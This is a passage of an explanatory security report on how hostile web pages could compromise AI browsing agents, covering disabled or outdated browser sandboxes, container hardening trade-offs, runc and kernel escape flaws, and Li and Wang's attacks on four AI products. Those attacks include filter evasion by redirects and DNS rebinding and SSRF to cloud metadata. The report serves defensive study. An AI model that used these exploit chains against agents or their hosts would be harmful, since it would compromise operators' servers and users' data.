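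Even a complete count wouldn't show whether the sandbox had weakened since 2025, because many of the recently fixed flaws may have been in Chrome for years. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google attributes the increase to better detection, including by AI, as Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

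Attackers are known to have used far fewer flaws. International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts eight exploited Chrome zero-days in 2025 and eight in 2026 up to 9 November, but doesn't separate out the sandbox escapes.

At least five of the eight flaws in 2026 gave attackers control of only the renderer. They include the CSS and XML flaws and the V8 flaw that Gulizia reported. Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)* (2026) and *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) describe the other two, which were also in V8. Google rated CVE-2026-87491 only Medium, so operators can't safely ignore flaws with lower ratings.

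The remaining three were CVE-2026-3909 in Skia, CVE-2026-3910 in V8 and CVE-2026-5281 in Dawn, which gives web pages access to the graphics hardware. The V8 flaw probably gave attackers control of only the renderer, because V8 runs a page's scripts there. The Skia and Dawn flaws are more likely to have been sandbox escapes. SecurityWeek's *Exploited Zero-Day Among 21 Vulnerabilities Patched in Chrome* notes that attackers often use flaws like the one in Dawn to escape the sandbox or run code, but Google hadn't released any details of the attacks. So probably between zero and two of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2026 were sandbox escapes.

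CVE-2026-9893 isn't in the best-known catalogue of exploited flaws, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps. The agency has therefore not confirmed any attacks with that flaw, though undetected attacks are still possible. The attackers who used the five renderer flaws may also have had sandbox escapes that nobody detected. They may have wanted only one website's data, or their targets may have been running without a browser sandbox.

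## Why do headless browsers often run unsandboxed or out of date?

Chrome on a laptop normally has a working sandbox and updates itself. An operator who runs the same browser in a container on a server may end up without a sandbox or automatic updates. An attacker may then be able to use published renderer flaws to run code in the container, without a zero-day or a sandbox escape. The operator may not notice either problem, because the browser still displays most pages correctly.

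### Why the sandbox fails to start

On Linux, Chromium builds the first layer of its sandbox with user namespaces, which programs in containers often can't create. Docker, a widely used container program, applies a default seccomp filter to every container unless the operator overrides it. According to Docker, this filter disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The disabled calls include unshare, which creates namespaces, and clone when used to create namespaces. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* shows unshare failing in a standard container with "Operation not permitted" and working once the filter is off.

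Chromium doesn't carry on without its sandbox when this happens. It crashes with the message "No usable sandbox!", as Puppeteer's *Troubleshooting* explains.

Restricting user namespaces helps protect the kernel. A program that creates a user namespace becomes an administrator inside it. It gains no extra rights over the rest of the machine, but it can now reach kernel code that ordinary programs can't, and a flaw in that code could give it control of the kernel. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* reports that attackers have repeatedly exploited kernel flaws this way. Chromium uses user namespaces to confine renderers, but they can also help an attacker break out of a container.

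Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has limited user namespaces since its 23.10 release. It uses AppArmor, a security system that can grant permissions to a program based on its location on disk. Ubuntu's rules let Chrome create user namespaces if it is in its usual folder, but they don't cover Chrome for Testing, a separate build that Puppeteer downloads to a different folder. Chrome may therefore work normally when a person opens it but crash when a script starts the downloaded copy on the same computer.

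Chromium offers developers three ways around Ubuntu's restriction, each with a drawback. They can turn the restriction off, but every other program on the machine loses the protection too. They can write an AppArmor rule for their browser's folder, but an attacker who puts a program named "chrome" there can use the same exemption. Or they can use the old privileged helper program, which leaves the restriction in place but may provide a slightly weaker sandbox. A developer without administrator rights must start the browser with --no-sandbox, which Chromium's guide says never to use on the open web.

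The same error can have other causes. *Fixing Chrome’s “No usable sandbox!” During Web Requests with Browsershot and Puppeteer* (Beales, 2026) describes a case where new AppArmor rules didn't fix it. The cause was a security setting in PHP-FPM, the service running the website's code, that stopped the service from creating namespaces.

Finding the right setting can take hours, while adding --no-sandbox takes seconds. Li and Wang found that many teams add it just to get the browser started. Even the error message may suggest running without a sandbox. In *Chromium sandboxing failed*, a forum post about the web-scraping library Crawlee, recent-teal quotes a message that recommends configuring the environment but offers launching without a sandbox as the alternative, then asks what the disadvantages of that would be.

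### What the tools do by default

Some developers run without a sandbox because they never turned it on. According to Playwright's *BrowserType* reference page, the launch option chromiumSandbox "defaults to false", so a script that doesn't set it starts Chromium without a sandbox, even on a machine where one would work. This is presumably why OpenAI's sample code turns the sandbox on explicitly.

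Playwright also supplies a Docker image, a package of files for starting a container. According to Playwright's *Docker*, the image runs browsers as root, the Linux administrator account, which can't use Chromium's sandbox. *Docker* advises against using the image to visit untrusted websites, and Playwright repeats the warning for version 1.57. For crawling, *Docker* recommends a separate user account and a modified seccomp profile. A developer who follows this advice still has to set chromiumSandbox to true.

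These defaults make sense for Playwright's original purpose of testing, because a company that tests its own website trusts the pages it opens. But a browsing agent built on the same library will open untrusted pages with the same settings.

Puppeteer runs the browser with its sandbox on by default, and its guide strongly discourages turning it off. But the guide's instructions for the hosting service Heroku and the testing service GitLab CI include adding --no-sandbox. Volunteers write much of the guide, which may explain the inconsistency. Puppeteer's official Docker image keeps the sandbox on, but the container needs the powerful SYS_ADMIN permission.

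Ready-made browser containers can have the same problem. In the 2024 GitHub discussion *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a maintainer of the browser service Browserless explained that its image added --no-sandbox automatically because it came without a suitable seccomp profile. The company's blog post *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker* now describes a non-root user with a seccomp profile as the safe fix and disabling the sandbox as "the common one". The browser container for Synapse, a data-analysis platform, also has the sandbox off by default, and operators have to supply a profile to turn it on, according to Synapse's *DevOps Guide*.

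The agent program OpenClaw has had trouble with a different restriction. *Browser Troubleshooting (Linux)*, written when the program was called Clawdbot, explains that Ubuntu installs Chromium as a "snap", a type of package with its own AppArmor restrictions. These interfere with how the agent starts and monitors the browser, so the guide recommends Google's Chrome package instead. Switching to Chrome removes the snap's restrictions but keeps the browser's own sandbox, which Ubuntu's rules allow when Chrome is in its usual folder.

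The word "sandbox" can also cause confusion. OpenClaw calls a browser in a container a "sandbox browser", but the term doesn't indicate whether the browser's own sandbox is on. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agents on clusters of servers, includes an example image with Playwright, Chromium and a non-root user. A script that used Playwright's defaults in this image would still start Chromium without its own sandbox.

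### Three repairs and what they cost

An operator whose browser won't start in Docker can change the user account, the seccomp profile or the container's permissions. The table compares these changes with using --no-sandbox, assuming the container otherwise has Docker's default settings and the host allows user namespaces.

| Change | Can Chromium's sandbox start? | Effect on the container boundary |
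|---|---|---|
| Add --no-sandbox | No | Unchanged |
| Use a non-root user only | No | Somewhat stronger |
| Use a non-root user and a tailored seccomp profile | Yes | Somewhat weaker |
| Use a non-root user and add SYS_ADMIN | Yes | Much weaker |

A non-root user is necessary for the sandbox to work but not sufficient, because Docker's filter also applies to ordinary users. For example, a comment in Puppeteer's sample instructions for building an image says that the new user account makes --no-sandbox unnecessary, but the command for starting the container also adds SYS_ADMIN.

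Playwright's tailored profile adds three system calls (clone, setns and unshare) to those that Docker's default filter allows. Any program in the container can then try to create a user namespace and reach the kernel code behind it, though Chromium's filter should still stop a compromised renderer from doing so. Docker generally recommends keeping its default profile, so an operator has to go against that advice to follow Playwright's.

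Adding SYS_ADMIN is a broader solution. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, and SYS_ADMIN covers unusually many of those powers. Docker's list includes mounting file systems, joining other programs' namespaces and loading small programs into the kernel. Li and Wang still suggest adding it as one correct way to repair the container, alongside a seccomp profile.

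Chromium doesn't need most of these powers. According to Docker's documentation, the kernel lets a program create a user namespace without SYS_ADMIN, so the obstacle is Docker's filter. Adding the capability helps because Docker relaxes the filter to match. In version 1.10, the filter blocked the same calls whatever capabilities the operator added, until a change called *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities*. Adding SYS_ADMIN now allows the three calls in Playwright's profile and many others, including the one for mounting file systems.

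Suppose the first supplier's page in the cardboard box example contains a renderer exploit. If the operator gave the container SYS_ADMIN, the attacker starts inside a working browser sandbox and can't use the container's extra permissions from there. But if the attacker escapes the browser sandbox, they can escape the container more easily. They can create a user namespace, become its administrator and attack kernel code that Docker's default filter would have kept out of reach. If they become root in the container, they get SYS_ADMIN itself.

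If the operator used --no-sandbox instead, the renderer exploit puts the attacker directly in the container, but the container still has its normal restrictions.

Whether --no-sandbox or SYS_ADMIN is better depends on what the operator needs to protect. When many users' sessions share one container, --no-sandbox exposes them all to the first successful exploit, so SYS_ADMIN is probably less harmful. If each container holds only one short task but the host runs many customers' containers, the container boundary matters more, which favors --no-sandbox. SYS_ADMIN is also a poor choice if the agent can run shell commands in the same container, because those commands already run outside the browser sandbox. In most cases a tailored profile is better than either, since it keeps the browser sandbox and gives up much less of the container's protection than SYS_ADMIN does.

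Some operators can't use every repair. Li and Wang note that managed container services such as AWS Fargate may not allow SYS_ADMIN. Operators who also can't change the seccomp profile may have to run the browser without a sandbox or move to another service.

A page can load correctly even if the repair failed. Synapse's guide recommends using Docker to check the running container's security profile. The anonymous Puppeteer Guide's *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox* also suggests inspecting the live renderer processes for seccomp restrictions. It recommends testing the browser with exactly the options the service uses, since a leftover option in the application can break the sandbox even when the container is set up correctly.

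### How browsers fall behind

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a deployment installing it. Desktop Chrome keeps this gap short by updating itself, but a browser controlled by a program usually stays at the same version until someone replaces it.

Headless browsers often run out of date partly because automation libraries are tied to particular browser versions. Each version of Puppeteer comes with a specific version of Chromium, the only one it is guaranteed to work with. Developers who choose another browser for Playwright likewise do so at their own risk. An automatic browser update could change the commands that the library relies on and break the service.

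A fix may therefore have to go through several steps before it protects an agent. Chromium's developers add it to the public source code, where attackers can read it too, and Google releases a new version of Chrome. The library's developers then publish a version that includes the new browser. Finally, the operator has to update the library, rebuild the image and restart the containers. The server's ordinary security updates don't cover a browser that came with a library.

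Google uses "patch gap" more narrowly, to mean the wait between the first two of these steps. In 2021, it announced that it would release major versions every four weeks instead of six, partly to shorten that wait. Even with the faster schedule, an operator who rebuilds the image only twice a year will run an outdated browser for months.

Playwright recommends pinning the Docker image to an exact version, because the library can't find its browser if the image and library don't match. *Puppeteer Guide* also warns that teams that don't specify versions may not know which browser they have in production. But someone has to keep updating the pinned version. Li and Wang found that some teams stay with old images they have already tested, because a new browser might display pages differently. An image still on Chrome 148 would miss the unusually large number of security fixes in the next two versions.

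Companies that build a browser around an AI agent face a similar delay. They usually add their own features to Chromium, so they have to merge each new Chromium version with their changes, test the result and send it to users. Even a product that updates itself promptly may therefore contain an old browser engine.

### How far behind are they?

For *Server-Side Browsers* (2022), Musch, Kirchner and colleagues looked for websites whose servers would open an address supplied by a stranger, for example to preview a link. In March 2021, before today's browsing agents existed, they visited the 100,000 most popular sites, of which about 79,000 loaded, and left addresses of their own in forms, web requests and a header that normally tells a site where a visitor came from. Each address was unique, so a visit to one revealed which site had triggered it.

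Servers for 4,850 sites responded, and 760 of these sites produced visits that ran JavaScript. Some of these visitors could have been people investigating a strange address in their records, so the researchers normally counted only visits within three minutes. They allowed more time for visitors with signs of automation, such as a window apparently larger than its screen. This left 254 sites with server-side browsers, including 14 of the 1,000 most popular.

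About a quarter of the automated requests gave obviously false details. The researchers couldn't trust the version a browser reported, so they tested each browser for 590 JavaScript features. For example, Chrome added WeakRef in version 84 and AggregateError in version 85, so a browser with only WeakRef had to be Chrome 84. When the test results disagreed with the reported version, the researchers used the newer version.

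They counted a browser as vulnerable only if it was Chrome 86 or older, or an equivalent version of a related browser. Flaws in those versions had been publicly documented, and proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is usable, were also public. By this measure, 168 of the 254 sites (66%) had a vulnerable browser. More than half of the browsers hadn't been updated in over six months. The most common version was Chrome 84, from July 2020, although Chrome 88 had been out for several weeks.

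The survey also found seven requests that identified themselves as PhantomJS, a headless browser whose creator ended development in 2018. Developers had downloaded it nearly 14 million times since then.

Musch and colleagues didn't run any exploits, so they couldn't tell how many of these browsers ran in a sandbox or on an isolated network. They also missed browsers that responded slowly or only worked for signed-in users. Those browsers might have been better or worse maintained than the ones they measured, so the 66% could be too high or too low. Browsing agents are newer products, often from companies with large security teams, so the percentage may be different for them.

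However, the problem seems to have continued. Li and Wang found outdated browsers behind several AI products. In 2026, the security company Trail of Bits, which had tested several AI browsers, reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that many ran Chromium builds "weeks or months behind on security patches". The company didn't name the products or say how many it had checked, so the proportion that were outdated can't be calculated.

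In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent reported a browser version three behind the researchers' own Chrome, or about three months at one new version every four weeks. Even if the agent reported its version correctly, OpenAI could have added newer security fixes without changing the version number.

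## How can code inside a container reach the host?

An attacker who escapes the browser sandbox, or finds it switched off, can run programs in the container under the browser's account. How easily they can reach the host depends on how the operator set up the container and how well the host's kernel is maintained.

### What a container consists of

To create a container on Linux, a program called a container runtime starts an ordinary process and has the kernel apply several separate restrictions to it, since Linux has no single container feature.

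| Part | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which files, processes, network connections and user accounts the process can see |
| Control groups | How much memory and processor time it can use, and which devices it can open |
| Capabilities | Which administrator powers it has |
| Seccomp filter | Which system calls it can make |
| Access-control module, such as AppArmor or SELinux | Which files and kernel functions it can use, even when the other parts allow them |

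Suppose the browser comparing box prices runs in a Docker container on the same server as the company's database. Namespaces hide the database's processes and files from the attacker. Control groups stop a hostile page from using up the server's memory, though they do little to prevent an escape. Capabilities matter mainly if the attacker becomes root in the container, because Docker gives that account only some of an administrator's powers. But the container's root is the same account as the host's root unless the operator has turned on user namespaces, so it may be able to change a protected host file that becomes visible in the container by mistake.

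Seccomp overlaps with AppArmor and SELinux, but it checks earlier. When a system call arrives, a seccomp filter can read its number and arguments, but not the memory that an argument points to. AppArmor and SELinux check when the kernel is about to open a file or create a network socket.

In 2026, Docker tried to stop containers from using AF_ALG, a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's cryptography. An older system call, socketcall, handles many network operations and takes their details by pointer, so seccomp couldn't block AF_ALG there without blocking the other operations too. Docker first blocked socketcall entirely, which caused problems for 32-bit programs. In version 29.4.3, it unblocked socketcall and added a rule against AF_ALG to its default AppArmor profile.

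The kernel that enforces these restrictions also handles ordinary operations, such as reading files, for every container on the server. A browser in one container and a database in another therefore use the same kernel. The restrictions limit what a process can request, but they can't protect against bugs in how the kernel handles permitted requests.

### Too many rights, or too much of the host

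Some escapes require no software flaw. A mount makes a host directory appear inside the container, and if the operator has made the mount writable, an attacker can change the files in that directory. An attacker can also use a mounted Docker socket to start a second container that has the host's whole disk mounted. Docker's "privileged" option removes most of the container's restrictions.

An unsafe mount can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2025, engineers at the Linux company SUSE found that one of their developer tools mounted the host's /dev directory, which contains the files for disks, terminals and other devices, into a container. According to Sarai's security advisory *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), they noticed because an update to the container runtime caused permission errors. The advisory reports no attack, and control groups might have stopped one by refusing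 access to the disks. The tool only needed terminals, and newer versions already gave the container a separate directory for them instead.

Some containers need access to the host's files. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, can run a copy of a container on every server to collect logs or monitor performance. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) notes that most such containers have host directories mounted for legitimate reasons. A browser rarely needs more than a folder for downloads. If an operator puts the browser and a monitoring program in the same container, an attacker who takes over the browser also gets access to the monitoring program's mounts.

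### Flaws in the software that starts containers

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all normally use a runtime called runc. It often runs as root on the host, and it handles files from the container's image, which a stranger may have made.

Sarai's advisory describes three flaws in runc that allow a full escape from the container. The first, CVE-2025-31133, is in how runc hides sensitive files under /proc, the directory where Linux kernel settings can be read and changed. runc covers each file with /dev/null, a special file that is always empty. If an attacker replaces /dev/null with a link to a different /proc file at the right moment, runc makes that file writable. One of the files at risk controls which program the kernel runs after a crash, and that program runs with full rights on the host. CVE-2025-52565 is a similar mistake involving the container's console. CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker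 redirect runc's writes.

To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker must start a container with custom mount settings, for example through a malicious image or Dockerfile. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fix all three. Running the container's programs as a non-root user blocks the first two, and so does a user namespace that leaves out the host's root account.

An attacker who gets in through a web page is in a container that is already running, and normally can't choose the mount settings of new containers, so these flaws are poorly suited to a browser exploit. They matter more if the agent can also build or start containers, as some coding agents can, because the attacker could then influence what runc receives.

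CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, says in *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) that an attacker who escapes a container might gain access to the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each Kubernetes server. That access would let them control every other container on the server, and they might go on to compromise the whole cluster.

Support for graphics processors (GPUs) adds more privileged software. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the host's GPUs, and part of it runs with elevated rights while a container starts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) records a flaw in this start-up code that lets an attacker run their own code with those rights. The record classes the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for files it needs in a place an attacker can control, and rates its severity 9.0 out of 10.

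According to Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, it affects every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable in only one operating mode. Installing a newer version fixes the flaw. Wiz had previously used similar container escapes to reach customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which run AI workloads for others.

The vulnerable code runs as the container starts, so the attacker presumably has to control the image beforehand, and an exploit delivered by a web page would come too late. Most headless browsers work without a GPU, so an operator can avoid this risk by leaving the toolkit off the servers that run them.

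### Flaws in the kernel

A kernel flaw is much more useful to an attacker who gets in through a web page, because they can often exploit it from an already running container with no special privileges.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which became public on 29 April 2026, is a flaw in the kernel's cryptography code. It lets an ordinary program change the page cache, where the kernel keeps the contents of recently read files in memory. The program can change the cached copy of any file it can read, four bytes at a time. The file on disk stays the same, but other programs that read it get the altered copy. According to Im, whose company Xint disclosed the flaw, it was in kernels from 2017 until the 2026 fix.

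The first published exploit for Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw, gave an ordinary user root rights on a machine without containers. A day after the disclosure, Stanescu (2026) wrote in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* that the flaw might also help attackers escape containers, but that nobody had published an exploit for this. On 1 May, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was "already in the wild" and that Kubernetes workloads were among those at risk. On 19 May, Im demonstrated an escape from an ordinary container to a root shell on a server in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

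Im's demonstration relied on the page cache, which all containers share even though namespaces give each one its own view of the file system. To save memory, the runtime on the test server shared its own program file with containers as read-only. Im used Copy Fail to alter the cached copy, and the host later ran the altered program as root. The attack needed an unpatched kernel and access to AF_ALG sockets. It also needed Kubernetes to start another program in the container, as happens when an administrator opens a shell there, and the attacker could not directly trigger this.

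Copy Fail can also harm other containers without an escape. Images consist of layers, and a server normally keeps one copy of a layer that several images share. Im altered a Python file from one container, and an unrelated payment service on the same server then loaded the altered file because both images included the same Python layer. A pool of browsing agents would be an easy target, since every container in it probably comes from the same image. If an attacker in one container could change the browser's files in all of them, separate containers wouldn't keep users apart. Scanners that check the image or the disk wouldn't detect the altered files.

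To fix a kernel flaw, the operator has to update the host and reboot it. Rebuilding the browser's image doesn't help, because the image contains no kernel. Stanescu notes that recent versions of Ubuntu install security updates automatically within 24 hours, but the old kernel keeps running until the reboot. A server that hasn't been rebooted for months can have the fix on its disk and still be vulnerable. Operators who can't reboot soon can block AF_ALG or disable the affected part of the kernel, since most programs don't use it.

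More kernel flaws followed quickly. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* covers one from early May and links to a notice about another, PinTheft, disclosed on 19 May. Ubuntu's *DirtyClone Linux vulnerability fixes available* covers a flaw in the same components as Dirty Frag, which researchers described in June. Operators who had blocked those components in response to Dirty Frag were already protected against DirtyClone. Whether code can use such a flaw to escape a particular container depends on whether programs inside it can reach the faulty kernel code.

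### What bypassing AppArmor gives an attacker

An attacker who bypasses AppArmor is still inside the container, although reports of such bypasses are easy to mistake for reports of a container escape. AppArmor adds restrictions on top of the kernel's other checks, so the attacker is still limited by the container's namespaces, capabilities, seccomp filter and file permissions.

The security company Qualys found three ways around Ubuntu's AppArmor limits on user namespaces. A program that uses one of them becomes an administrator only inside its own namespace, so Ubuntu argues that the bypasses give an attacker no more than most other versions of Linux already allow. The attacker still needs a kernel flaw to get further.

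The runc flaw CVE-2025-52881 can be exploited in two ways. In the simpler one, runc starts a container without the AppArmor or SELinux restrictions it should have. This doesn't allow an escape by itself, but it lets an attacker exploit CVE-2025-31133, which Docker's default AppArmor profile would otherwise block. In the more serious one, the attacker escapes by using runc's own privileges on the host, which requires no second flaw and which AppArmor can't prevent.

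Losing AppArmor matters more in a container whose other protections are already weakened. If the operator has added SYS_ADMIN to get Chromium's sandbox working, Docker's seccomp filter no longer blocks mounting, and the AppArmor profile may be the main protection that still blocks it. An attacker who became root in that container and bypassed AppArmor could be close to escaping to the host.

AppArmor is also kernel code and can have memory-corruption flaws. Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) describes some that could in theory lead to a container escape.

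### Two boundaries, one kernel

On Linux, the same kernel enforces both the browser sandbox and the container, so a single kernel flaw that the renderer can reach may let an attacker escape both.

*From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025), by Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, shows how the first half of this can happen. A researcher on the team discovered CVE-2025-38236 in a rarely used option for sending data between programs on the same machine. Chrome doesn't use the option, but its seccomp filter allowed the type of socket involved and didn't check which options a renderer used with it.

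The researcher assumed that an attacker could already run machine code in a renderer on a Debian desktop, and wrote an exploit that went from there to the kernel without taking over the browser process. As proof that it could change the kernel's memory, the exploit altered the system details that Linux reports about itself. The flaw affected Linux 6.9 and later. The kernel's developers have fixed it, and Chrome now also blocks the option in renderers.

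The test didn't include a container, but Docker's default restrictions probably wouldn't have helped. A system call from a renderer in a container must pass two seccomp filters. Docker's is the looser one because it has to suit all kinds of programs, many of which need these sockets. An attacker who controls the kernel can then change the records the kernel uses to keep a container's processes apart from the host.

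Chrome's filter had accidentally exposed obscure kernel features before. Project Zero lists three examples, including a form of memory allocation that almost nobody uses except on large database servers. Such features tend to have more bugs than common ones, and automated testing can miss those bugs. In 2024, a testing tool took about two months to find a closely related flaw, which it triggered with six system calls in the right order. CVE-2025-38236 required eight, and it went unnoticed until the researcher read the code in June 2025.

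Many flaws still defeat only one of the boundaries. A mistake in how Chromium's browser process handles Mojo messages doesn't let an attacker out of the container, and an attacker confined to the renderer can't use the runc flaws. Copy Fail probably falls between these cases and CVE-2025-38236. The attacker needs a file they can read, and a sandboxed renderer has access to almost none of the file system, so the flaw should be much easier to use when the browser runs with --no-sandbox.

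### How a shared flaw changes the odds

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this dependence could matter. Suppose that an attacker targets one agent and that

- the chance of a working renderer exploit is 0.5
- the chance of then escaping the browser sandbox is 0.1
- the chance of then escaping the container is 0.2

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of reaching the host |
|---|---|---|
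| Both boundaries, fully independent | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 1% |
| No browser sandbox | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |
| Both boundaries, plus a 3% chance of one kernel flaw that defeats both | 0.5 × (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 × 0.2) | About 2.5% |

In the last row, the attacker still needs the renderer exploit. After that, there is a 3% chance that a single kernel flaw lets them reach the host. In the other 97% of cases, they have to defeat the two boundaries separately, which works 2% of the time and so adds about 1.9%. The single kernel flaw therefore accounts for about 60% of the total risk.

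In this example, the browser sandbox cuts the attacker's chance by a factor of about 4.5, instead of the 10 implied by the independent figures. Without the sandbox, the same 3% flaw would bring that chance to about 11%.

The shared flaw also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose Chromium's developers halve the chance of a browser-sandbox escape, from 10% to 5%. If the boundaries were independent, the attacker's chance of reaching the host would also halve, to 0.5%. With the shared flaw, it falls only from 2.5% to 2%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw instead, perhaps by rebooting promptly into new kernels, lowers the attacker's chance to about 1.7%. Running browsers in microVMs or under gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself, puts them behind a boundary with a separate kernel, which the shared flaw can't defeat.

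The chances of success at each stage can be correlated even when the stages share no flaw. An attacker with an unpublished renderer exploit is more likely than most to have a browser-sandbox escape too. An operator who leaves the browser six months out of date may well leave the host's kernel out of date too. In both cases, multiplying the average probabilities for each stage would underestimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

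## Has a web page been shown to take over an AI agent's host?

Researchers have taken control of servers behind commercial AI products by getting the products to open a web page. The strongest public evidence is a February 2026 white paper by Li and Wang, which describes attacks on four unnamed products. At least two ran their browsers without a sandbox, and the paper doesn't describe a container escape in any of the attacks. A month later, a software developer claimed that attackers were already using a longer chain that escaped both the browser sandbox and the container to reach the host, but the published records don't support that claim.

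### Five stages of an attack

Li and Wang had already presented their work at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, in 2025. They divide an attack on a server-side browser into five stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker looks for features that make the service fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. Page summaries and link previews are obvious candidates, but a tool that produces PDFs or a chat window that loads images may work too.
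2. Evasion: the attacker gets past the service's filters. An address may pass a check and then redirect the browser elsewhere. In DNS rebinding, a domain name leads to one machine when the service checks it and to another when the browser loads the page.
3. Fingerprinting: the attacker's page works out the browser's version by testing its features, as Musch and colleagues did in their survey.
4. Exploitation: the page runs an exploit that works on that version.
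5. Post-exploitation: the attacker makes use of the access. If the browser sandbox is on, they first need an escape. If it is off, they can immediately search for access keys, explore the internal network or attack other services.

Evading filters matters more when attacking a service than a person, because a company that opens addresses for strangers will often check them first, while a person's browser opens almost any link they click. All four products had some kind of filter, and the researchers got past every one.

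| Case | Filter | Chrome version | Browser sandbox | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of approved websites | 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| 2 | List of approved addresses for screenshots | Older version, number not given | Apparently on | Code running in the browser, access to cloud metadata |
| 3 | Removal of script tags | 121 | Not stated | Control of the server |
| 4 | Refusal to open the test address | 122 | Off | Control of the server |

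### How the filters failed

In case 1, an AI search product would open only websites on an approved list. The list included large search sites whose result links go to the search site first, which then redirects visitors to the address written in the link. Li and Wang put the address of their own page into one of these links. The product let the browser open the link because it led to an approved site, and that site redirected the browser to the researchers' page.

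Checking the address again after every redirect would probably have stopped this attack. It wouldn't help if an approved site displayed the malicious content itself, as happened in case 2.

The product in case 2 took screenshots of approved addresses, including those on its own domain. Its AI reading feature analysed a page and put some of the page's content into its answer, and its sharing feature gave each answer a public address on the same domain. The researchers asked the reading feature to analyse a malicious page and shared the answer, which put code from their page at an approved address. They then requested a screenshot of that address.

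The reading feature used the latest browser, but the screenshot feature used an older one that was easier to exploit. The researchers passed the code from the reading feature to the screenshot feature so that it would run in the older browser. An operator who checked only the reading feature would have missed the outdated browser.

In case 3, the product opened addresses that users mentioned in conversation and removed every script tag from the pages so that no JavaScript would run. But a page can contain scripts in other places, such as an instruction for what the browser should do when an image fails to load. The researchers used one of these. Turning off JavaScript in the browser would have been more reliable, but then the agent couldn't have read pages that need it, such as a price list that a script fills in.

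In case 4, an AI search product refused to open the researchers' test address. They left their server running, and three days later it logged a visit from the product. A separate indexing system had been collecting addresses from users' queries and fetching them in batches when it was idle. Users couldn't see this system, and the product's documentation didn't mention it. The refusal applied only to the part of the product that users dealt with directly, so the researchers didn't have to defeat it.

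Li and Wang conclude that companies rely too heavily on address filters and often overlook browsers like those in cases 2 and 4. A browsing agent's own browser may therefore not be its operator's weakest one. A well-isolated agent could still pass an address to a preview tool or indexer that runs an old browser on a less protected server.

### What the exploits achieved

In cases 1, 3 and 4, the researchers began with an N-day, so the operators could have blocked those exploits by updating their browsers. In case 1, the N-day and a V8 sandbox bypass were enough to control the server because the browser sandbox was off.

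Case 3 required two V8 sandbox bypasses because the browser prevented the researchers from writing machine code into the memory set aside for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs in web pages. They got around this by using one bypass to learn where things were in memory and the other to redirect the running program. The browser sandbox was probably off, since none of the three flaws Li and Wang describe is a browser-sandbox escape, but they don't say whether it was.

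Case 2 is the only one in which the sandbox seems to have been on. The researchers could run machine code in the browser, but they couldn't open the file in which Linux lists a process's memory regions. A process can normally read its own, so they took the failure as indirect evidence of a sandbox. They don't report escaping from it.

Li and Wang instead demonstrated harm through server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request the attacker couldn't send directly. They reached the cloud provider's metadata service, which provides a rented server with information about itself and may also provide access keys. They don't say what data they obtained, or whether they needed the browser exploit to get it. Case 2 shows that an attacker may reach something valuable without leaving the browser sandbox, but it isn't a takeover of the host.

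### How much the tests prove

In cases 1, 3 and 4, the researchers say they gained control of "the server". But they also say AI companies typically run browsers in long-lived containers, and the paper describes no escape from one. The browsers may have run directly on the servers, or the researchers may have controlled only a container and called it the server.

The ambiguity matters most when a host runs other customers' containers. An attacker who mainly wants data that passes through the browser may not need to escape the container.

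Nobody outside the companies involved can easily check the results, because Li and Wang don't name the products or quote any response from their makers. They do give version numbers and describe the defences they ran into, which makes their accounts more credible. They also use the paper to introduce their own protective tool, SEChrome, so they have some interest in presenting the problem as serious.

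The tests don't show how common the problem is. Li and Wang write that they tested "several" products and found "multiple" at risk of remote code execution outside the sandbox, but they don't give either number. They add that the affected products serve over one billion users in total, but nobody knows how many of those users' tasks went through a vulnerable browser.

It is also unclear how long the browsers had gone without an update. Fayolle and colleagues had Chrome 144 on their own computers when they tested agents. At one version every four weeks, Chrome 120 to 122 would have been about 20 to 22 months older. But Li and Wang don't say when they ran their tests, so their browsers may have been less out of date at the time.

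In every case, the researchers supplied the address themselves, as an ordinary user of the product could, so they didn't have to persuade a model to leave its task and visit a strange page. An attacker can do the same wherever a product opens addresses for anyone who asks, which makes the tests realistic for public services. They are weaker evidence about a company's private agent, which an outsider could reach only by placing text or links where the agent will find them. Korgul and colleagues showed that this can work, but didn't put a browser exploit on the page where the agent landed.

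### The chain that Davis described

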